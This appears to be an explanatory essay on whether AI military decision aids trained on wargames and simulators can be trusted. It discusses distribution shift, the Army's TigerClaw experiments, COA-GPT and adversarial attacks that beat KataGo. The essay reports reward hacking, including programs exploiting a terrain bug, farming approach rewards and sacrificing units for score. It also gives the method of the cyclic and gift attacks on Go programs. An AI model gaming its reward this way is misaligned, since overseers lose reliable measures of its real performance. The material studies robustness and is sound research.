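# Whether AI decision aids trained on wargaming data can be trusted in battle

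## What a battle decision aid is and what it learns from wargames

A battle decision aid is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action for a commander or staff, who then make the decision. Much of the literature calls it a decision support system. Such systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early ones as intricate decision trees and the recent ones as products of machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from large volumes of data. A common output is a course of action (COA), which is one candidate plan for reaching a military objective, with forces, timing and routes. In four of the seven steps of the American joint planning process, planners develop COAs, wargame them, compare them and have the commander approve one. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids*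 (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that the whole process takes months and many meetings, which is one reason planners want software to do part of it.

A wargame is a rule-governed model of a conflict in which players' decisions change the outcome. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes the traditional form, in which players write orders for their forces, adjudicators carry the orders out, experts determine the results of combat, and the next turn begins. The players may also be programs. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports on a contest in which US Marines and others are to fight simulated battles against an AI-controlled adversary. A simulator is software that computes the results of moves, and it can play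 many battles without human players. Large wargames now use simulators alongside human players and adjudicators. In Global 21, which involved more than 700 people at the US Naval War College for nine 20-hour days, simulation tools helped the adjudicators work out whether each side had found and was tracking certain surface ships.

Johnson and colleagues use an invented case to explain what an aid should do. A Blue landing ship must land marines and their anti-ship missiles on one of five islands, at night and without radio or radar emissions. A destroyer covers it from a distance and can make its signature look like a landing ship's. Red has decoys, several types of anti-ship missile and shore-based ballistic missiles. Suppose a developer builds the aid, it plays this landing many thousands of times in a simulator, and its plans win nearly every time. On the night of the real landing, the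 destroyer reports a line of unlit barges moored across the approach, with several hundred civilians on board. None of the simulated battles included moored barges or civilians. The staff enters the report as best it can, and the aid returns a recommendation as quickly as before and in the same format. The commander must then decide whether the thousands of simulated wins are any reason to follow it.

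### Why developers turn to games

Real battles leave few usable records. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study by the American research institute RAND, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) examined tasks in command and control (C2), the military term for directing assigned forces. For personnel recovery, the search for and rescue of isolated people, they found no simulator and only dozens of past cases. The outputs of the US Army's planning process have no standard form, and staffs do not routinely record them. Secrecy makes records even scarcer. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that an enemy conceals its most valuable capabilities, which are often also its rarest.

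Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), of the US Army's research laboratory, note in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* that computer games resemble war in that several participants manage resources on incomplete information and command units to secure parts of a map or neutralise an opponent. A researcher can try a new idea in such a game at once and easily run the battle again. Wargames among people do not allow this. The US Air Force's GE 26 wargame of March 2026 took more than 150 participants two weeks and, according to Jamison (2026) in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, got through six moves of 24 hours each. Analysts can study the resulting dataset, but six moves are very little for a program to learn from, however many orders each contained.

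### Training by trial and error, training on logs, and testing

People often confuse three different uses of a game. One is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A program starts with more or less random moves in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for how the battle goes, and adjusts itself so that moves that led to high rewards become more likely. After enough battles it has a policy, a rule that assigns a move to every situation. The program learns this policy entirely from the simulator's map, units and reward, and from whichever enemy it fought there. The method is also slow. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a framework for generating and evaluating tactical courses of action, describes the time needed for pure trial and error as prohibitive, and combining it with imitation learning as a promising way to reduce that time.

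In imitation learning, a program trains on wargame logs that pair each situation with the move a player made, and it learns to make the same move. This requires no reward and far fewer battles than reinforcement learning. But the logs cover only the situations that players reached, and they reflect those players' habits.

Researchers can also use a wargame only to test a model trained on other data, such as general text. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, studied escalation by having AI players play out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. If a model with no wargames in its training data fails such a test, the failure is not evidence against training on wargames.

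Some aids run simulations without learning from them. The method in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) supports a mechanised battalion during a fight. It generates thousands of alternative actions and searches for better ones as the battle changes. It estimates the outcome and rate of advance of each action from field manuals based on historical experience, so its estimates have the same gaps as the manuals.

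What an aid of 2026 learns from depends on its task. Programs that generate COAs mostly rely on a simulator for trial and error, imitation or search, and those with published details are largely research prototypes. Aids that find objects in images or merge sensor feeds learn from sensor data. Wood and colleagues cite Palantir's MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars and acoustic detectors. Chat assistants use large language models, which learn mainly from general text. Scale AI markets a chat assistant, Donovan, that a customer can train further on classified government data. Wargames are usually used to test such assistants rather than train them. Probasco and colleagues tabulated eleven aids and projects, and only two of the descriptions mention wargaming. One is for Anticipe, a tool from the French company Thales with a built-in wargame, and the other is for Wolf Howl, a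 Johns Hopkins project to let commanders try out strategies. Neither description covers the training data. Armed forces classify much of this work, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge they had to infer some details.

### Distribution shift

A model's training distribution is the range of situations in the data from which it learned, together with how often each occurred. Developers normally measure a model on situations from the same pool, so the score is a weighted average. Let p(x) be the share of simulated battles that contain situation x, and s(x) the chance that the aid's plan succeeds in it. The measured success rate is then

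S = Σ p(x) · s(x).

When the aid is in service, situations occur in different proportions, q(x), so the success rate that matters to the commander is Σ q(x) · s(x). Any difference between p and q is distribution shift. If both contain the same situations in different proportions, analysts can reweight the old results. If p(x) is zero, however, s(x) has no effect on S, so an aid with a measured success rate of 99 per cent might fail every time in that situation. An input from such a situation is called out-of-distribution. Since no two real situations match exactly, in practice an input counts as out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data in a way that affects the result.

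The landing on the islands can go wrong if conditions differ from the rehearsals. Every rehearsal had clear weather, but on the night heavy rain shortens the range of the destroyer's infrared sensors. Probasco and colleagues describe a similar problem with a civilian program that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A program that learned from Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Enemy behaviour can change too. Red's ballistic missiles were designed for use against carriers, and Johnson and colleagues leave open whether Red would fire them at a landing ship. If every simulated Red held them back, the aid's plans will not account for them. The barges are a further problem because the simulator has no entry for that kind of object.

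How a model handles an unfamiliar observation depends on how it was built. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple classifier of enemy behaviour. Past observations are points in a space, the points form clusters, and a new observation takes the label of the nearest cluster. The program may attach a likelihood based on the distance to that cluster compared with the distances to the others. Suppose one observation is at distance 1 from the cluster "probable attack" and distance 3 from the next, while another is at distances 100 and 300, far from everything on record. The ratio is the same, so a rule that uses only the ratio labels both as probable attacks, with equal likelihood. Larger models are more complicated, and developers can add novelty detection, a check that flags unfamiliar inputs.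 Without such a check, a model that must choose among known labels will assign one even to a new kind of observation.

### Bounded games and unbounded battlefields

Training data for a game can in principle include every kind of thing that can occur, because the rules list them all. Go has more positions than any computer could visit, but every one is an arrangement of black and white stones on the same grid. Military simulators have longer lists. The US Air Force's AFSIM has models of ships, tanks, aircraft, satellites and cyber agents, and nothing outside its library can occur in a run. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) compares planning programs on 50 synthetic scenarios from five templates. Even within those limits, the result depended on the opponent. The friendly side's win rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent when the simulated enemy could draw on eight sampled replies.

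Nobody can list in advance all the kinds and combinations of inputs that could arise on a battlefield, and the enemy has good reason to add new ones. Wargames with human umpires are less open-ended than battle, but a player can still propose a move the rules don't cover and have an umpire rule on it. Players lose some of that freedom as software takes over the adjudication.

Walsh and colleagues tried to put numbers on the gap between games and C2. They took ten games and test environments common in AI research, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, and ten C2 processes, and scored each on ten traits that make a problem hard. A score of 0 means that the trait is absent and 4 that it is present to a large extent. The median game had 2.5 of the ten traits, and the median C2 process had 9. A selection of their scores:

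| | Change in the environment | Shortage of data | Clutter and noise | Missing information | Operational risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StarCraft II | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Master air attack plan | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensor management | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Personnel recovery | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Nuclear retargeting | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In Walsh and colleagues' comparison, all ten games score 0 for change in the environment, while all ten C2 processes score at least 1. They define this change by how quickly the context moves away from earlier ones and makes past learning outdated, which is also called distribution shift. Complexity scores were about equal for games and C2 processes, so success at very complex games is weak evidence of fitness for C2.

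These scores call for some caution because the researchers rated the games from documents and their own experience but based the military ratings on interviews with active-duty experts. Their list of games also includes Tetris but no professional wargame. StarCraft II has five of the ten traits and bridge has six, so a serious military simulation would presumably score closer to the C2 processes than the median suggests. It would still score 0 for change if its rules stayed fixed.

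Probasco and colleagues raise similar doubts from the user's point of view. They want a commander to ask how well defined an aid's scope is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators understand its output. A tool that computes which ground a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow scope, and developers can test it thoroughly. Users may be tempted to give an all-purpose assistant that identifies units, analyses intelligence and drafts courses of action tasks that nobody has tested. Probasco and colleagues are especially wary of prediction. Weather forecasters have enormous amounts of data and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, and nobody has comparable data or laws for an enemy's decisions. Some uncertainty is also irreducible, just as the results of a thousand coin tosses do not reveal the next one. They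 argue that simulated data are useful only as far as the simulation is accurate. Engineers can check that accuracy for missiles, tanks and ships, but few models of tactics and operations that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. Probasco and colleagues do not reject decision aids for these reasons, and the remedies they propose concern the people who use them.

### Whether wider simulation can close the gap

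One argument for more simulation is that people working without an aid also struggle. Johnson and colleagues point out that human crews also meet new weapons and unfamiliar waters without applicable training, and that replanning by hand takes so long that staffs do not do it at all. An aid that replays the battle after each new report would at least examine options that nobody had time for. On this view, gaps in the training data should be filled by simulating more weather, more enemy tactics and more kinds of object, and the model should be retrained whenever the real environment changes. Walsh and colleagues lend this some support, since they recommend new test environments that resemble C2 tasks more closely. Computing time is a practical obstacle, but using more machines reduces it. Two of the simulators in the naval study run at no more than five times real speed, so 10,000 six-hour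 battles would take at least 500 days on one machine, or five days on a hundred.

Simpson and colleagues accept that synthetic data are the only realistic way to train a program for a future high-intensity war, but doubt that the data will be good enough. A highly detailed model of the battlefield is very difficult to validate, and it ties the aid to the scenarios its builders specified. A more abstract model, for advice at the strategic level, leaves out details that may prove decisive. In both cases the data contain the builders' assumptions about how the enemy will fight, and the model will misclassify events when the enemy fights differently. Retraining may not fix this, because a team can keep updating a model that stays wrong. Simpson and colleagues would therefore automate some tasks more than others. Full automatic control may be worth the risk against incoming hypersonic missiles,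 where delay is fatal, but not for a decision to launch such missiles, where context matters more than speed.

The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. More varied simulation plainly helps with rain, sensor ranges and any enemy tactic or object, such as a barge, that a designer thought to include. The hard case is an object that no designer thought of. More varied simulation helps there only if training on great variety also makes a model better at handling kinds of input that were absent from its training. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between a policy trained in a simulator and a language model.

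## Commanders trained in simulated battles: the US Army's StarCraft II experiments

The US Army's research laboratory has tried both a language model and a policy trained in a simulator on the same fictional battle. Military experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote the scenario, called TigerClaw. A Blue task force with tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery and aircraft must cross a dry riverbed, destroy the Red force and seize an objective on the far side. *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes the first attempts to train an "artificial commander" for TigerClaw, which are among the published cases closest to a decision aid that learns everything from a game.

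### Building the battle

Goecks and colleagues needed a simulator that ran faster than real time, could run on many machines at once, and let a program read the state of the battle and send orders. No military simulator met all their requirements, so they adapted StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction game in which players can command hundreds of units. They used the game's editor to draw a desert map of 256 by 256 tiles, crossed by a riverbed that vehicles could pass only at a few points. They then turned the game's units into military ones, so that a "siege tank" became armour, a "hellion" mechanised infantry and a "banshee" aviation.

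The weapon ranges came from open sources and the speeds from the scenario's operations order. The researchers estimated how much damage each unit could do and absorb, and chose values that kept the fight balanced. What a program learned about the strength of a tank company therefore depended partly on these estimates. Most units had a single weapon, although a real company carries several kinds. Blue units did not fire, even in self-defence, unless the player or program ordered it. Red either followed a fixed script or launched an all-out attack controlled by the game's built-in computer opponent.

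### Observations, actions and rewards

At each step, the program received 20 small images of the battlefield, each 64 by 64 pixels, and 13 other numbers. It then output an action, such as selecting a unit, moving, patrolling or attacking, and a position on the screen. It earned a reward of 10 points when Blue units crossed the riverbed and 10 for each Red unit destroyed. It lost 10 points when Blue units retreated across the riverbed and 10 for each Blue unit destroyed.

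In reinforcement learning a move counts for what follows it as well as for its immediate reward. The quantity to maximise is the return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Goecks and colleagues used an algorithm called A3C, which trains a neural network with two outputs. One output gives the probability of each action. The other, V(s), estimates the return still to come from situation s. After a move that earns r and leads to situation s′, the algorithm can calculate

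A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If A is positive, the move turned out better than expected, and training makes it more likely in similar situations. If A is negative, training makes it less likely. Twenty copies of the program fought separate battles at the same time and pooled what they learned.

Tactics and doctrine affect this procedure only through the points, so a Blue unit that crosses the riverbed, destroys one Red unit and is then destroyed earns the program a net 10 points. Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that their policies will sacrifice units for a higher final score, and that a human commander might not accept this. A larger penalty for losses could correct the problem, but they found it hard to balance against the other goals.

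### How the trained commanders scored

Goecks and colleagues ran the trained program through TigerClaw 100 times, and a human player fought ten battles against the same computer opponent. The program scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer Blue units. The researchers claim that such programs can significantly outperform people, but ten battles by one player are weak evidence for that. The program they tested had trained on 8,000 battles, but elsewhere they say training requires over 40 million steps, which at their own rate is about 64,000 battles or five days of computing.

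The researchers repeated the exercise in OpSim, a military simulator that connects to command software the Army already uses. The program received 17 numbers, including position, damage, fuel, ammunition and distance to the goal, and chose among 12 simple actions. It trained on 212,000 battles in 44 hours. The researchers then compared it with a commander that followed rules military experts had written from doctrine. Blue lost about 4 units per battle under the rule-based commander and 0.4 under the trained one, while Red's losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The trained commander sent only tanks and fighting infantry into action and kept its vulnerable units away from the enemy, a tactic an officer could recognise and defend.

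A later study of the same scenario makes the StarCraft result look less secure. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, trained programs on about 112,000 battles each. Some learned by plain trial and error. Others followed a curriculum, in which the program first took over near the end of a battle that a human had fought well. Once it matched the human's score from there, it had to take over earlier, until it could fight the whole battle. Average losses were as follows:

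| | Blue units lost | Red units lost |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 |
| Curriculum, battlefield image | 2.94 | 13.17 |
| Curriculum, numbers only | 10.66 | 13.08 |
| Trial and error, battlefield image | 13.57 | 15.02 |
| Trial and error, numbers only | 11.22 | 12.33 |

Plain A3C, which had slightly outperformed a human in 2021, lost four to five times as many Blue units as the human did in the later study. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the later one changed the observations and let the program aim only at the nine cells of a coarse grid. But a result that depends this much on the set-up is a weak guide to performance in another battle. At 10 points a unit, the human expert was about 40 points ahead of the best program on casualties, not counting any points for crossing the riverbed, though Waytowich and colleagues describe the program as a match for the expert.

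All these programs fought their test battles in the scenario they had trained on. Narayanan and colleagues set out to learn how to make a trained commander perform reasonably when "previously unseen details" appear, but they spent their first year building the tools and report no test of this. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on a simulator for cyber attack and defence, notes that reinforcement learning researchers do not usually test on problems other than the training problem. The TigerClaw scores therefore measure success under the previous section's p(x), with p concentrated on one battle.

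### Programs that exploit the simulator

In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that their program was driving armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. A flaw in the simulator allowed this, and the program earned more reward by doing it. This is a serious problem in TigerClaw because the terrain's main difficulty is its shortage of crossing points, and a program that can cross anywhere does not learn to win under that constraint.

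The researchers report that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone studies the finished policy closely. During training, people mostly watch the score, which rises in the same way whether the program has found a good flanking route or a hole in the terrain model. Goecks and colleagues see some benefit in the episode, since a program that finds loopholes can help engineers repair a simulator. They also recommend better tools for replaying and inspecting what a trained commander does.

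A much older program found winning strategies that broke no rules. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller with a fleet designed with the help of his program Eurisko. Entrants had a budget of a trillion credits and a long rulebook for building warships. Eurisko pitted designs against each other in simulated battles and kept the changes that helped. Most human entrants built fewer, more mobile ships, but Eurisko's large fleet of slow ships with many small weapons won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat ran the program again and won, partly because his fleet destroyed its own crippled ships so that they would not slow down the rest. Lenat said about 60 per cent of the credit was his, because he kept weeding out the program's bad ideas.

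Eurisko's fleets were designed to win under a game's rules. Lenat never offered them as advice about real ships, and no admiral would take them that way. The second victory also depended on a new search under the new rules, so it isn't evidence that the 1981 fleet would have coped with them. A TigerClaw commander could likewise give advice that suits the simulation's rules but not a real battle, and the error could be harder to spot. A plan that relies on tanks being somewhat tougher than they really are would look like ordinary good tactics, whereas someone watching a replay would notice tanks driving through an impassable riverbed.

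A program can also learn the wrong behavior from its reward. In *AGAMOTTO*, a squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California. The three training variants with the highest average rewards, between 7.75 and 8.66, killed nobody. The only variant that killed any enemy soldiers averaged 2.04. *AGAMOTTO* suggests that the program settled too early on a mediocre route. The reward for approaching the enemy is another possible cause. Each decision that brought the squad closer earned 0.002 points, and an episode lasted up to 5,000 steps. If the program made one decision per step, it could collect as much as 10 points just by approaching, compared with 5 for destroying the enemy squad plus 0.45 for each soldier killed.

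### COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) instead gave TigerClaw to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and a related model that also accepts images. They trained neither on any battles. Everything specific to the task was in the prompt, which began with an instruction to act as a commander's assistant and included short excerpts of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence. It also contained the objective, a description of the river and its four bridges with their coordinates, and a list of every unit with its type, side and position.

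The model returned a named plan, a short rationale and one command for each Blue unit. The only two commands available were to move to a point, fighting whatever the unit met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The commander could then ask for changes in ordinary language. Once the simulated battle began, each unit followed its command until the battle ended or a new plan arrived.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. With text alone and no human comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the trained programs of 2022. With two rounds of comments, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. COA-GPT's plans lost more Blue units than the other methods did, which the researchers attribute to its giving a single command at the start. The human and the trained programs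 could give new orders throughout the battle.

Several features of the trial make the system look better than it is. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan differ little, and the 50 runs, ten for each of five plans, are closer to a sample of five. The human comments were the same every time and contained much of a plan. In the second comment, the human told the model to hold one named bridge with the scout unit alone and to send the other ground forces in two groups against the enemy's artillery. Red's ground units went to fixed positions at the crossings and opened fire when Blue came within range, while Red's one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol.

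The result is still the best evidence in this group of studies that an aid can handle a battle it did not train on. The model had no practice in TigerClaw and did better than programs trained on 112,000 battles. Goecks and Waytowich claim that it adapts to new forces and new terrain without retraining. It can accept a new description and return a plan within seconds, but they left testing the quality of such plans to future work, along with adding a Red commander who reacts. They do not appear to have published that test since. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2024), in *LLM-PySC2*, tried language models on a wider set of StarCraft II tasks and found that they could win complex scenarios but did not consistently make correct decisions. Both studies used models that are now at least two years old, and newer ones may do better. Scholars have also used the theory of war to criticise COA-GPT.

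In the landing with the moored barges, the TigerClaw policies have no input that could represent the civilians aboard. A staff officer could describe the barges in COA-GPT's prompt, and the model's rationale would probably include something sensible about them. But the plan itself would still consist of commands to advance or attack, and because the simulator that scores it has no civilians, harm to them would not lower the plan's score.

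### Varying the simulator during training

The main remedy for narrow training is wider simulation, usually in the form of domain randomisation. The designers choose some quantities and give each a range. Every training battle draws a new combination ξ from these ranges, and training looks for the policy π with the highest average return,

E[G(π, ξ)].

Goecks and colleagues recommend this, with varied terrain, forces and locations, and call it an open question how much variety is enough.

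Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) measured the effect of such variety outside the military. In *Brittle by Design?*, they trained programs to assign tactics to a fleet of firefighting aircraft in a simulated wildfire. A program trained only on an easier scenario did no better than random choice in a harder one, although the aircraft and the available tactics were the same. A program trained on the harder scenario kept most of its advantage in the easier one. A program trained on both, with no more training in total, matched each specialist in its own scenario and did best overall. This supports the remedy and also suggests that designers should include hard cases. However, the combined program was tested only on the two scenarios it had practised, so its success does not show how it would handle a third kind of fire. All the programs also had perfect, up-to-date information, which a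 commander in battle never has.

Varied scenarios make training harder, so developers limit the variety. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), a study of combat simulation, generated ten random scenarios and cycled through them, so that the program saw some variety but could also learn by repetition. *The MAL Simulator* notes that the best policy for a wide range of problems may not be the best for any one of them. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) tried to make larger battles manageable by splitting command among several levels of learning programs, but the first tests showed no improvement.

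*AGAMOTTO* takes the opposite approach and trains a new policy for each mission, within a six-hour limit, on a model of the actual ground. This removes much of the uncertainty about terrain. But the prototype's simulated soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them, which is a large omission for a fight in a village, and repeating the training does not fix it.

Domain randomisation has the same weakness. It averages only over the quantities in ξ, and everything else stays the same in every battle. If designers vary the rainfall and the width of the riverbed but leave the faulty terrain rule unchanged, the program can exploit the fault on every map. Training may still produce habits that happen to suit a new situation, such as keeping a reserve, but designers cannot tell from the training score whether it has.

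Black and Darken (2024) quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a problem designers face here: nobody can list the things that would not occur to him. They hope that artificial opponents with their own goals will solve this by finding moves officers would not think of. Such opponents improve on a scripted Red because a learning enemy can find weaknesses in Blue's policy without anyone listing its tactics beforehand. Waytowich and colleagues could not use the usual form of this training, in which a program plays against itself, because Blue and Red had different units. A learning Red is still confined to the moves the simulator allows, so it can surprise Blue with a new tactic but cannot introduce a new kind of object. Training against it also doesn't protect Blue from every tactic, since researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs that learned by playing against themselves.

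## Superhuman Go programs beaten by unfamiliar play

Go lacks most of the complications that make the TigerClaw scores hard to interpret. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a computer can generate as many games as the budget allows. The best programs are also far stronger than any person. If one of them fails badly, a faulty simulator or a small dataset cannot be the reason.

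In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and an opponent who fills them all captures the group. The experiments below mostly concern KataGo, a free program that plays whole games by itself. Professionals also use it to analyse positions. In that role it resembles a decision aid, because it recommends a move and estimates the chance of winning.

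### How self-play leaves gaps

KataGo learns only from games against itself (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). As in the TigerClaw programs, a neural network rates the possible moves and the current position, here by the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search follows promising moves and replies several steps ahead and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each step of this search is called a visit, so more visits mean a longer search. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training adjusts the network to reproduce the search's choices and to predict who won. The improved network then guides the next round of games. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

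This training data contains only the positions that two copies of the same program happen to reach when they play each other, each choosing moves it rates highly. As the copies improve, they play moves they rate as poor less often, so the positions that could follow from those moves also become rarer. The network may badly misjudge one of these positions, but if neither copy plays towards it, few games will correct the error. Such a position has a tiny p(x), whereas the p(x) of the moored barges was zero.

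Self-play training gave reasons to expect few serious errors of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play should also find any easy exploit and teach the program to counter it. The paper's experiments tested whether a real program is this hard to exploit.

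### An opponent trained against KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, which let the adversary predict KataGo's replies during its own search, but they did not use the network's weights.

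A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. Without search, KataGo passed too early and lost 99.9 per cent of games. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost every game.

They repeated the training against the patched program, this time with about 14 per cent of KataGo's training budget, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game. The attack also works without the patch:

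| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. More search can correct its mistakes. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing mistake at 1,600. But in five positions from games it lost at a million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

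KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning gave no useful warning. The estimate stayed above 99 per cent for most of a typical lost game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Someone using the program as an adviser would have seen confident recommendations until the game was lost.

*Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for these failures. The network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. Around a large ring, the information could return to its starting point, and the network would count the same liberties two or three times. A method that handled rings correctly would be harder to learn, and large rings are so rare in self-play that learning it would bring little benefit. The network handles small rings correctly because they occur constantly. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the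 pattern of failures.

Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

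### Average-case and worst-case performance

Let V(π, μ) be the chance that program π beats opponent μ. Average-case performance is a weighted average like the success rate S, but over opponents. It equals Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ), where w(μ) is how often opponent μ turns up. Worst-case performance is the lowest V(π, μ) against any opponent. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's V is close to 1 against even the best professionals, but it is 0.027 against the cyclic adversary, so its worst case is at most 0.027. If one opponent in 10,000 used the cyclic attack, KataGo's average would fall by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a normal set of test games.

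The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. A program can therefore beat professionals and still lose to a player that amateurs beat, so strength in Go is not a single scale.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This training worked against the attack they knew about. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, reports that a network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games.

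*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this and two other defences would hold against an adversary trained against the defended program. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached the level of top human players.

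| Defence | New adversary's method | KataGo's or new program's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
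| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, puts the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network at 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits, down from 65 per cent at 4,096. After nine rounds of training, KataGo also beat the earlier adversaries in nearly all games. But it had learned to handle only particular rings, and it lost again when the ring's size or the stones inside it changed. Such changes would barely trouble a human player. The separately trained adversary reached its 81 per cent win rate with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing.

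The gift attack, which does not involve rings, exploits a Go rule against recreating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves, but the network still did not use that information in a situation where it rarely mattered.

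The original adversary beat the new transformer program in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, without any training against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues rule out the convolutional design as the cause and suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore strange positions. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would resist such attacks. Training against a varied population of opponents might also work better, but they did not test it.

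### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a 2026 version. The program's strength in ordinary play is not in doubt. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Pelrine, by contrast, had been able to give an earlier version a nine-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) attributes Shin's win in the deciding game to calm territorial play and does not mention a cyclic attack, so the match is weak evidence on whether that weakness remains.

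The match also showed that unfamiliar play can unsettle human players. KataGo's second move in the first game was one people rarely choose. Shin thought it had set the program back about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost. He then won the next two games. A fixed network cannot adjust between games in this way, so the same attack will keep working until someone retrains the network.

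Other researchers have looked for weaknesses using less demanding methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a program fails, without training an adversary. It does not depend on how the program was built. The method would help developers find faults before a program enters service, but it would also help attackers find them.

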